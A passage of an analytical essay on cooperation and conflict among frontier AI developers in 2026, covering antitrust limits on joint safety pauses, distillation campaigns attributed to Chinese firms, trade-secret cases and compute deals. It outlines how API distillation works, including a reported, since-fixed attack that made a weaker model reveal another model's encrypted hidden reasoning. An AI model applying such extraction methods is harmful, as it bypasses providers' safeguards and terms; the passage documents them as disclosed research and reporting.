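In the second version, the developers sign a contract to commission outside tests, notify one another of failures and pause together. Any firm that breaks the agreement faces financial penalties, and an independent arbitrator settles disputes. This version carries the greatest legal risk, because a court could condemn it outright. Felstead observes that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties, would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had restricted competition. A judge who found the contract illegal would be unlikely to make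 B pay the penalty, so A would have little more than B's word.

In the third version, each developer signs its own contract with the same auditor, which tests all their models and tells every developer to stop if any model fails. Alaga and Schuett, who stress that they are not antitrust experts, hoped that using a third party would avoid some of the legal trouble. Felstead finds this version easier to defend than a direct agreement, but notes that one firm's failed test would still keep another firm's product off the market.

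Recent cases about hotel prices suggest that separate contracts with an intermediary may not protect rivals from antitrust claims. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that in July a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against Atlantic City casino hotels that used the same pricing software, reasoning that each hotel allegedly knew its competitors were also giving the software private data. In 2025, another appeals court upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas hotels. The comparison with an AI auditor is imperfect because the auditor would not need to handle prices. But the developers would join because they knew their rivals had accepted the same duty to stop.

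METR's work at both Anthropic and OpenAI does not raise this problem, because neither company has promised to stop if METR finds something dangerous at the other. Holland & Knight also notes that a developer can take in embedded evaluators without coordinating with its competitors.

In the fourth version, the law requires the tests and a regulator orders the pause. This removes most of the antitrust risk, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Competitors can generally ask the government for such a law together, because American courts protect such petitions.

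Congress was not close to passing a compulsory pause in 2026. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept independent reviews. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) lists these duties but no joint pause. In September the bill was still waiting for a committee hearing. Trahan published a revised outline on 19 November, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff).

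### The argument over an exemption

Amodei wrote in his September essay that the government would not have to join the developers' talks but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". But Lehane said OpenAI's discussions with Anthropic and Google needed no waiver, and Altman wrote that OpenAI did not have to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports.

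The two companies may both be right, because they were probably talking about different things. Developers can discuss safety tests and accept outside evaluators under existing law. Amodei's second step, a common limit on the rate of progress, is much harder to defend. A waiver for conversations would also not be enough, since the companies would have to act on what they agreed.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson suspected the companies of trying to protect themselves from competition. If they ask for new regulations and an exemption at the same time, he said, "all of my alarm bells go off". The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that he stressed this was his personal opinion. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a small group of companies with shared commercial interests should not write the rules behind a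 waiver.

Their concern is reasonable where a standard requires expensive audits. It applies less well to sharing jailbreaks, which could make small companies safer if they were allowed to take part.

Stanley Woodward, who was in charge of the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. On 17 September he offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern and said the department was considering whether to update the 2014 guidance for AI. No developer had yet asked for a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, but only five days had passed since Amodei's essay, so this is weak evidence that the companies weren't serious. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption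 that would allow a coordinated slowdown. This exemption would go much further than the narrow waiver Amodei had described.

Two former antitrust enforcers thought no exemption was necessary. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, said existing laws could deal with dangerous and defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division in the same period, argued that the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and that AI companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

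Kanter's first point is convincing for threat warnings and joint tests. His second does not address Amodei's main worry, that a careful company will lose its place to a careless one, because this could happen even if the careful company made its own model safe. A law binding every developer would solve that problem and leave the decision with elected officials instead of the companies.

Most outside experts preferred guidance to an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected the views of antitrust specialists in November. The most common answer was that ordinary law is adequate but the agencies should explain how it applies, for example by answering requests for business review letters promptly. One contributor warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition. Another doubted that, after the engineers' case, the agencies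 could lawfully weigh safety against lost competition at all.

### Does uncertainty deter cooperation?

Felstead argues in both works that companies may avoid useful cooperation because they fear a lawsuit, even one they would probably win. He asks for clear, narrow rules on safety work rather than a general exemption for AI developers.

Anthropic raised this concern before the 2026 debate. In a 2024 submission to a US government agency, it asked regulators to explain what safety coordination the law allows. Later that year, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors, leaving companies with less guidance. By June 2026 the two agencies had opened a public inquiry into such collaboration, and several respondents asked them to protect safety work by AI developers.

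The fear of litigation proved justified on 18 September, when four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI (under its newer name, SpaceXAI) and Google in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. Their evidence includes the July letter by AI employees and the public replies to Amodei's essay on 12 September (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers accept that each company may slow down on its own, but argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

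The claim looks weak based on what is publicly known, because neither Altman nor Musk agreed to a limit on training or releases. The subscribers would also have to show that they were harmed. In a separate case described by The Legal 500, Judge Rita Lin dismissed consumers' claims that Google's agreements had held back innovation in search. The consumers had offered no evidence that better search products would have been available without the agreements. The AI subscribers would face a similar difficulty, particularly after Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models in November. But even a weak case takes time and money to defend, and it may make company lawyers more cautious.

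### The exemption in the defence bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had tried to create an antitrust exemption before Amodei's essay. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year. Because Congress passes this bill every year, members often attach proposals that would struggle to get their own vote.

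A vote to begin Senate debate on the bill failed 50 to 46 on 14 July, short of the 60 votes needed, after Democrats objected to military action involving Iran and to the level of spending. The House passed its own version on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The two chambers still had to agree on a common text.

Negotiators had not finished the bill by late November, and the exemption had not become law by the start of December. By then the public debate over the bill's AI provisions was mainly about exports of advanced chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push by both parties for stricter controls in the final text. There was no public sign that the exemption would survive the negotiations. If it is left out, its supporters will have to start again in January,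 when Democrats take control of both chambers.

The Justice Department had not offered protection for safety talks between competitors either. On 3 December it published a nine-page memo on how companies should use AI, which Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, describes as a reminder of their obligations under current law. Smalley's account covers internal controls and criminal misconduct but mentions no such protection.

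### Has the law stopped any cooperation?

No documented project between frontier developers is known to have ended because of antitrust law. The best candidate for an exception is the second round of cross-testing between OpenAI and Anthropic, which reportedly collapsed for unknown reasons. Ehsan lists three drawbacks of such tests, and antitrust law is not among them.

Other projects went ahead despite the legal uncertainty. Legal work may have slowed the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, but the members still signed it. In April 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were reportedly working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models. Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said his team monitored such matters, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). In September, the same three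 companies were planning a joint standards body without an antitrust exemption.

The public record cannot fully show whether competition law has deterred cooperation, because lawyers advise against projects in private and some ideas may never have reached the contract stage. Still, a developer that blames the law for its inaction could request a business review letter, and none is known to have done so by December 2026.

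Competition law is a serious obstacle to a joint pause or a common ceiling on capability, but it doesn't explain why rivals haven't matched the steps Anthropic took alone. OpenAI could, without anyone's permission, adopt its own 14-day wait before using a new model in AI research, just as it agreed in September to admit evaluators.

Antitrust law makes it risky for a developer to promise publicly that it will slow down if its rivals do, even though such a promise can be useful. The promise invites rivals to make an agreement, and in their lawsuit the subscribers treat replies to such an invitation as evidence of a conspiracy. Slowing down without asking for anything in return is legally safer, but it leaves the developer exposed if its rivals don't follow, which is the problem Hobbes described.

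## Accusations of copying, espionage and theft

A developer that holds back can also lose its lead to rivals that copy the models it already sells. They can do this by distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of the developer's models. American companies have accused Chinese competitors of distillation since January 2025. Anthropic alone attributed about 190 million exchanges with Claude to five of these competitors between March and July 2026.

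### How distillation works

In the 2015 paper that made the technique well known, Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean of Google trained a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher" by using the probability that the teacher gave to every possible answer. For example, if the teacher labels a picture of a wolf as 90% "wolf", 9% "dog" and almost 0% "bus", the student learns that wolves look more like dogs than like buses, which it could not have learned from the correct label alone.

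A company that uses a rival's API usually sees only the text of the answers, so it works differently:

1. It collects prompts that cover the ability it wants, such as fixing software.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, with as much of the teacher's reasoning as it can extract.
3. It throws out bad answers, often with a model as the grader.
4. It trains its own model to predict the saved text token by token.

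The teacher can also act as a judge, scoring answers that the student writes, and the student then learns from the scores. DeepSeek used Claude this way, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

Distillation is cheap because the developer of the copied model has already paid for the research and the failed experiments. The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying* gives Alpaca as an early example. Stanford researchers built it in 2023 by training a small Meta model on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model. The examples cost less than $500. Larger campaigns are still inexpensive. Three million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $150,000 at $25 per million tokens, roughly what Anthropic charged for output from its best public model in early 2026.

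A developer that copies a rival's model still needs a capable model of its own to start from and chips to train it. It also has to wait until the rival has built something worth copying.

### Ordinary use, breach of contract and theft

Most distillation is legitimate. Developers use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and anyone may distil a model whose licence allows it.

A customer that has agreed not to train a competing model on a developer's outputs breaches its contract if it does so. OpenAI's services agreement generally forbids such training, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. The developer can close the account or sue. If the customer also used false names or stolen payment cards, it may have committed fraud, regardless of how it used the outputs. American trade secret law permits reverse engineering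 but not misrepresentation, so a court might treat a company that used fake accounts more harshly than one that bought access openly.

Theft of model weights is much more serious than distillation, because the thief gets the exact model without training anything and can strip out the safeguards. There is no public case of one frontier developer stealing another's weights. American officials still often call distillation theft, as in the April 2026 White House memo covered by Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

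### Why distillation is hard to prove

An accuser has to show that someone sent a suspicious set of prompts, that a particular company was behind them, that the company trained on the answers, and that its model improved as a result. The accuser's logs are direct evidence of only the first point.

Even that takes some interpretation. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which any business might send. Anthropic becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations of it arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

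Finding the company behind the accounts is harder, because Anthropic does not sell Claude in China and Chinese developers reach it through resellers. These resellers run large networks of fake accounts and mix distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. In one case, Moonshot AI allegedly sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts over ten days, or fewer than six per account per day, which would not look unusual for a real customer. A developer can also buy saved conversations from a reseller without sending Claude any requests, as the Chinese company SenseTime allegedly did.

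Outsiders cannot see what data a company trained its model on, and a resemblance between two models is weak evidence of copying. When DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, the model sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. DeepSeek might have distilled OpenAI's models, or V3's training data might have included many ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online.

Anthropic sometimes has better evidence because the companies it accuses of copying also use Claude to write code. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. If so, Anthropic could see what SenseTime intended to do with Claude's answers. But Anthropic has not published the underlying records, so readers have to trust its description.

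### The accusations of 2025 and early 2026

OpenAI made the first major accusation in January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. It told reporters that it had some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, but published none. In September 2025, in material accompanying a paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the underlying model had trained on web pages that could include AI-generated text.

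Three American developers made broader claims in February 2026. According to the policy site Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect outputs systematically. Google described similar attempts on Gemini, including one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, but did not publicly name a company.

Anthropic gave the most detail. On 23 February, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 150,000 of these to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax.

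Anthropic said it had traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, and that details of the Moonshot requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This is good evidence of deliberate targeting if Anthropic identified the accounts correctly.

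### Larger claims in the summer and autumn

In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of what it then called the largest attack of this kind on the company. In a letter to American lawmakers, described by Lawfare, Anthropic reported 28.8 million exchanges from more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. By September, it had accused seven Chinese developers and given totals for five of them.

| Developer | Exchanges reported | Period in 2026 | Average per day | Main method alleged |
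|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | About 1.6 million | Making Claude write its reasoning into its answers |
| Moonshot AI | 23 million | May to July | About 250,000 | Passing its own customers' requests to Claude and saving the replies |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | About 860,000 | The same, mainly for users of coding tools |
| Zhipu AI | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 | Using Claude to clean up captured reasoning |
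| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 | Replaying its own users' conversations through Claude |

The periods differ too much to rank the companies by their totals. DeepSeek sent requests more than three times as fast as Moonshot, though its total is smaller. The Alibaba and June figures also overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice.

Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly gave Claude's answers to some customers who believed they were using Kimi or a DeepSeek model. This sent Chinese users' files to an American company. Anthropic describes footage of one person from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu, uploaded by someone it thought was probably linked to the Chinese military.

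OpenAI published its own case on 30 September, in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users had sent 16,000 requests designed to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. OpenAI linked a core group to people associated with Moonshot but was not sure that everyone involved belonged to the same operation, and it did not disclose how many attempts had succeeded, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

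Moonshot had denied in July creating Kimi K3 by distillation, after the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused it of large-scale copying. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had used OpenAI's outputs, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation* reports. His caution makes OpenAI's later accusation somewhat more credible, because the company did not simply repeat the government's claim.

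The Information then reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. Its sources were anonymous, and nobody has published logs or training data to support the claim, according to IBTimes UK.

### What outsiders could confirm

Independent researchers confirmed that one of the alleged methods worked. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hide some of their models' reasoning by encrypting it before sending it to the customer. The customer's software returns the encrypted block with the next request so the model can continue where it stopped. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (August 2026), the researchers gave a strong model's block to a weaker model from the same developer, which wrote out the hidden reasoning in plain text.

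The researchers reported the flaw to all three companies and could not repeat the attack afterwards. OpenAI confirmed the flaw, according to Tom's Hardware. The paper makes the accusations more plausible, because both OpenAI and Anthropic described attackers replaying reasoning in a new conversation. But it cannot show who used the method before the companies fixed the flaw.

Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's international name), and claimed that distillation was the core of these companies' development. They thought the Chinese government probably knew about it. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because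 it left out the cost of the distilled data.

Some of the details are inconsistent. The agencies claim that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, long after the original V3 and R1. The agencies may have meant DeepSeek's later updates to both models, but the dates would still be wrong. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI released under a permissive licence, so distilling it does not breach OpenAI's terms the way distilling GPT-5 would.

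These errors do not undermine the basic charge, because several companies independently reported many of the same firms. People working for Chinese developers very likely queried American models on a large scale and hid who they were. It is much less certain that this is the core of Chinese AI development, because nobody outside the companies can measure how good Kimi or Qwen would have been without those queries. American government testers rated Zhipu's GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity, but their tests did not show where that ability came from.

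### The charge against the accusers

Critics reply that American developers built their own models on other people's work without asking. Fortune (2026) discussed Anthropic's February complaint alongside the company's agreement to pay authors $1.5 billion. A federal judge ruled in 2025 that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that Anthropic had no right to build a library from pirated copies. OpenAI also faces copyright suits from newspapers and authors.

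The comparison has merit because OpenAI trained its models on text by people who had never agreed to it, yet forbids customers to train competing models on those models' output. Its legal position is also weaker than it may sound, because American copyright law generally does not protect text written by a machine, so a complaint would rest mainly on contract. However, the writers' grievance does not excuse using stolen payment cards or passing customers' files to another company without telling them.

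*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, responds to the accusation against Alibaba. Alibaba had not replied to the newspaper's request for comment. The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who called distillation a common industry technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". The technique is common, but that does not answer the claim about fake accounts. Anthropic accused SenseTime three months later.

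Anthropic has commercial and political reasons to complain. It used its February post to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China, which would also hold back its competitors there. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, also connects distillation to China's growing shortage of computing power. But if copying is an easy way around that shortage, export controls are less effective than Anthropic suggests.

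In October, Anthropic also claimed to have cut extraction by 90% to 99%, and to have turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of paid traffic to do so, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*. Anthropic published no revenue figure. Refusing this business was more self-defence than restraint, because a company that expects a copy to take its customers has a selfish reason to refuse the copier's money.

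Defences can also hurt honest customers. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, testified to the Senate that companies have to trade misuse prevention against easy access. The American agencies recommend secretly changing the answers given to suspected distillers, and Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that providers can quietly switch these users to weaker models. A legitimate business wrongly suspected of distillation would then get worse answers without knowing why.

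### Rivals share evidence against outsiders

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about distillation by early April 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that they did this through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that already passes on warnings about jailbreaks.

Public statements support the report. Anthropic had written in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other AI laboratories, and that partners had seen some of the same actors on their own platforms. OpenAI said in September that it had given the Forum its findings about the July campaign. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the two companies cooperated despite the well-known tension between their chief executives.

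Each company sees only part of a campaign that spreads across several providers. If Anthropic bans a group of accounts and shares their payment details and network addresses, OpenAI can look for the same people among its own customers. Without this exchange, a ban by one company may only move the problem to another. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up on Claude Fable and switched to an older Claude model and another American developer's best model because it judged their safeguards weaker. Sources cited by IBTimes UK also claimed that Anthropic's tighter security had pushed distillers towards OpenAI.

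Anthropic asked other developers to strengthen their defences against copying. A company hostile to all its rivals might instead have been glad for its own defences to drive copiers to a competitor. The request was partly self-interested, because a Chinese model trained on GPT-6 Astra would also compete with Claude.

The arrangement is another counterexample to the loose claim that rivals never cooperate. It is very weak evidence against the strict claim, because the three companies joined forces against competitors who were taking something valuable from all of them, as Hobbes would have expected. Companies also give up little by sharing account details.

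xAI is not a Forum member, although the American agencies list its Grok among the models that Chinese companies distilled. Cooperation would be harder if one Forum member distilled another's models, because the others would have to decide whether to share evidence against a partner. No public case has yet forced them to make that decision.

The arrangement also stretches the Forum's rule that members may use shared information only for safety and security. Anthropic argues that distillation is a security problem because copied models lose the original's safeguards. That argument is reasonable for a model that can attack computer systems. But identifying copiers also protects revenue, and The Decoder reports that American authorities put the losses from distillation at billions of dollars a year.

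The government encouraged this cooperation. In an April memo, Kratsios wrote that the White House planned to give American companies information about foreign distillation campaigns and help them coordinate, according to the security association ASIS International. The three companies had started sharing before then, so the memo was not why they began, but their continued cooperation is weaker evidence of what they would do on their own.

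### Theft by employees

An employee can take things that no API reveals, such as source code, chip designs and plans for data centres. The clearest proven case involves Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer whom the US Justice Department first charged in 2024. Prosecutors alleged that he copied confidential files to a personal account while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies. The files described the chips, networks and software that Google uses to train AI models.

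In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of trade secret theft. On the espionage counts, the jury found that he had intended to benefit the Chinese government, a stronger finding than any court has made about distillation. The verdicts do not establish that a rival frontier developer ordered the theft or used the files.

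The best-known dispute between American developers began in August 2025, when xAI sued its former engineer Xuechen Li, alleging that he had taken secrets about Grok before accepting a job at OpenAI. A judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI there. Courts can issue such orders before a trial to prevent possible harm, so the order did not establish that he had stolen anything.

xAI sued OpenAI itself in September 2025, claiming that it had hired xAI employees to obtain source code and knowledge of how xAI builds data centres so quickly. OpenAI denied this and called the suit part of a campaign of harassment by Musk. Judge Rita Lin, who later ruled for Anthropic against the defence department, dismissed the complaint in February 2026 but let xAI file a revised one. She found that xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI had encouraged the employees to steal secrets or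 had used any that they took.

She distinguishes an employee's dishonesty from the company's. A company can benefit from hiring someone who brings stolen files, but it has attacked its rival in Hobbes's sense only if it sought the files or knowingly used them.

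## Supplying, cutting off and hiring from rivals

Companies that are in lawsuits with each other over trade secrets still do business together. SpaceX, xAI's parent company, rents data centres to Anthropic and offers OpenAI's models in its coding tool. OpenAI and Anthropic both run their models on competitors' computers. These deals give each company something it can withdraw from another, and several developers have done so or threatened to.

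### Who supplies whom

Anthropic must spend at least $276 billion with Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (Hindustan Times) reports how much the suppliers have invested in Anthropic, and *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation* (IBTimes UK) gives the end dates of the three contracts.

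| Supplier | Customer | Computing the customer has agreed to buy | Supplier's investment in the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Anthropic | At least $121.3 billion, up to July 2033 | About $23 billion, with $20 billion more tied to performance targets |
| Amazon | Anthropic | At least $110 billion, up to April 2036 | About $18 billion, with up to $15 billion more on conditions |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | At least $44.9 billion, up to May 2033 | Up to $5 billion, agreed in November 2025 |
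| SpaceX | Anthropic | Up to $120.5 billion, up to 2029, but either side can leave in 2027 | None known |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | $250 billion, agreed in October 2025 | A stake of about 27% in October 2025 |
| Google | OpenAI | Undisclosed sum, since 2025 | None known |

Google's sales to OpenAI are the most surprising, because ChatGPT threatens Google's search business. OpenAI needed more capacity than Microsoft could supply, and Google evidently preferred earning the revenue to leaving a rival short of capacity. Microsoft made a similar choice when it began supplying Anthropic after building much of its AI strategy around OpenAI. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) points out that Microsoft now earns money whichever of the two is ahead.

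The suppliers also depend on their customers. The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years*, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for roughly half of the $2 trillion in outstanding orders at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle in spring 2026.

Google, Amazon and Microsoft also sell Claude to their own cloud customers, keep a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic. These sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the three companies can see its prices and commercial terms and could favour their own models. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* adds that regulators have examined these ties for antitrust problems.

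### What each side would lose by breaking a deal

Mint's *Explained* reports that Anthropic must pay the difference if it spends less than $110 billion with Amazon, and that it can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach. Leaving Amazon would therefore save Anthropic no money. It would also mean moving its work to other machines, which Anthropic expects would be costly and slow and could make its computing less efficient.

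If Amazon and Google cut off Anthropic, they would lose one of their largest customers and probably a good deal of money on their shares in the company. Bloomberg calculates that Amazon has an economic stake of about 9% and Google one of at least 6.6%. A supplier that wanted to hurt Anthropic would do better to keep to its contract and promote its own models over Claude.

These contracts show very little about whether rivals can trust each other without an enforcer. American courts can compel payment or award damages, so a developer can sign such a contract with a company it deeply distrusts, as long as it trusts the courts.

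Courts are less able to protect a model's weights, which Anthropic has to put on a competitor's machines to run Claude there. A judge could punish a supplier that copied the weights but could not undo the copying. Anthropic presumably relies on its own security measures and on the supplier's fear that no other customer would trust it again. That fear does not depend on a court, and it resembles Hobbes's answer to the fool, that people who break their agreements cannot count on others to accept them as allies.

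### Anthropic and SpaceX

In February 2026 Musk wrote that Anthropic's AI hated several groups of people and called this "misanthropic and evil", according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. Less than three months later, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Musk explained that nobody at Anthropic had set off his "evil detector", as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Musk's SpaceX has rented out access to its supercomputer's 220,000 Nvidia GPUs*.

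Both companies had more practical reasons for the deal. Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth in a year, but in the first quarter of 2026 it was growing at an annual rate of 80-fold, so it had to limit customers' use of Claude. SpaceX may have given up little. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed architecture design* argues that the centre's mixture of chips made it poorly suited to training Grok, and xAI kept the newer Colossus 2 for that purpose. Musk was also suing OpenAI at the time, as Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) notes, so the deal strengthened his opponent's main competitor.

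This agreement is a better test of trust than the long cloud contracts because both sides can leave it fairly soon. SpaceX first disclosed a price of $1.25 billion a month, or nearly $45 billion by May 2029, and said either company could end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Musk wrote that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. By October the companies had raised the price to about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity. They had also moved the first date for giving notice from about August 2026 to January 2027, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026), which worked out the dates from the two companies' filings.

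After five months, the rivals had more than doubled their business with each other. They had also made the deal harder to leave, which suggests that at least one of them didn't want to rely on the other's goodwill alone.

Either company could seriously harm the other by ending the deal. Anthropic could lose the capacity before replacement capacity is ready, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). SpaceX earned 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue from one unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. In November, Musk responded to an unconfirmed report that the deal would end by mid-2027, saying that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite to happen. Neither company is known to have given notice, according to *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (Infobae, 2026).

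If both companies stay after the last lock-in ends in March 2027, it will be because the arrangement suits them. Even then, neither relies much on the other's word, because Anthropic pays monthly and a court could enforce the notice period, which is worth about $9.3 billion at full price.

### Anthropic cuts off Windsurf and OpenAI

A developer can also refuse to sell its models. Refusing is ordinary competition when the developer is enforcing terms the customer already knew and gives people who built products on the model time to adjust. It goes beyond ordinary competition when the developer punishes someone else for dealing with a rival.

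In spring 2025, news outlets reported that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, a start-up that made a coding tool, for about $3 billion. In early June, Windsurf said Anthropic had cut off nearly all its direct access to several Claude models with less than five days' notice. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also said Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for lasting partners.

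Both reasons are understandable, but OpenAI had not bought Windsurf, and the deal collapsed in July. Google then paid about $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hire its chief executive and some of its researchers, and the start-up Cognition bought what was left. Windsurf's users had lost a product they relied on because of the planned sale to OpenAI. Anthropic restored access once Cognition owned the company.

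Anthropic's decision to cut off OpenAI's access to Claude became public on 1 August 2025. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product. The company told the magazine Wired that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, in direct breach of these terms. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' systems was standard in the industry, and called the decision disappointing because its own API remained open to Anthropic.

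Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, though it did not explain to Wired how this would work. We can't tell from that summer's cross-evaluation whether Anthropic kept its word, because OpenAI had already finished testing. But Anthropic was willing to treat safety tests differently from product development, even in a quarrel with its main competitor.

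This was ordinary competition, since any company may stop a competitor from using its product to build a rival one, and no third party lost access. OpenAI's response is more interesting for Hobbes's argument, because OpenAI had an easy way to retaliate and did not announce that it would.

### OpenAI, Cursor and the November deadline

A year later OpenAI tried to cut off Cursor, a tool that a competitor already owned. Cursor helps programmers write and review code, and it became popular partly because users could choose among models from several developers. In April 2026 SpaceX obtained an option to buy Cursor's parent company for $60 billion, with a $10 billion fee if it did not, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*. SpaceX completed the purchase on 14 August.

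On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it would end Cursor's access on 12 November and would not supply any new models before then. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because two of Musk's companies, xAI and Twitter (after he bought it), had broken them before. The evidence against xAI is unusually good. American developers have spent two years trying to prove that Chinese companies distil their models, whereas Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that Musk admitted, under cross-examination in his suit against OpenAI, that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models.

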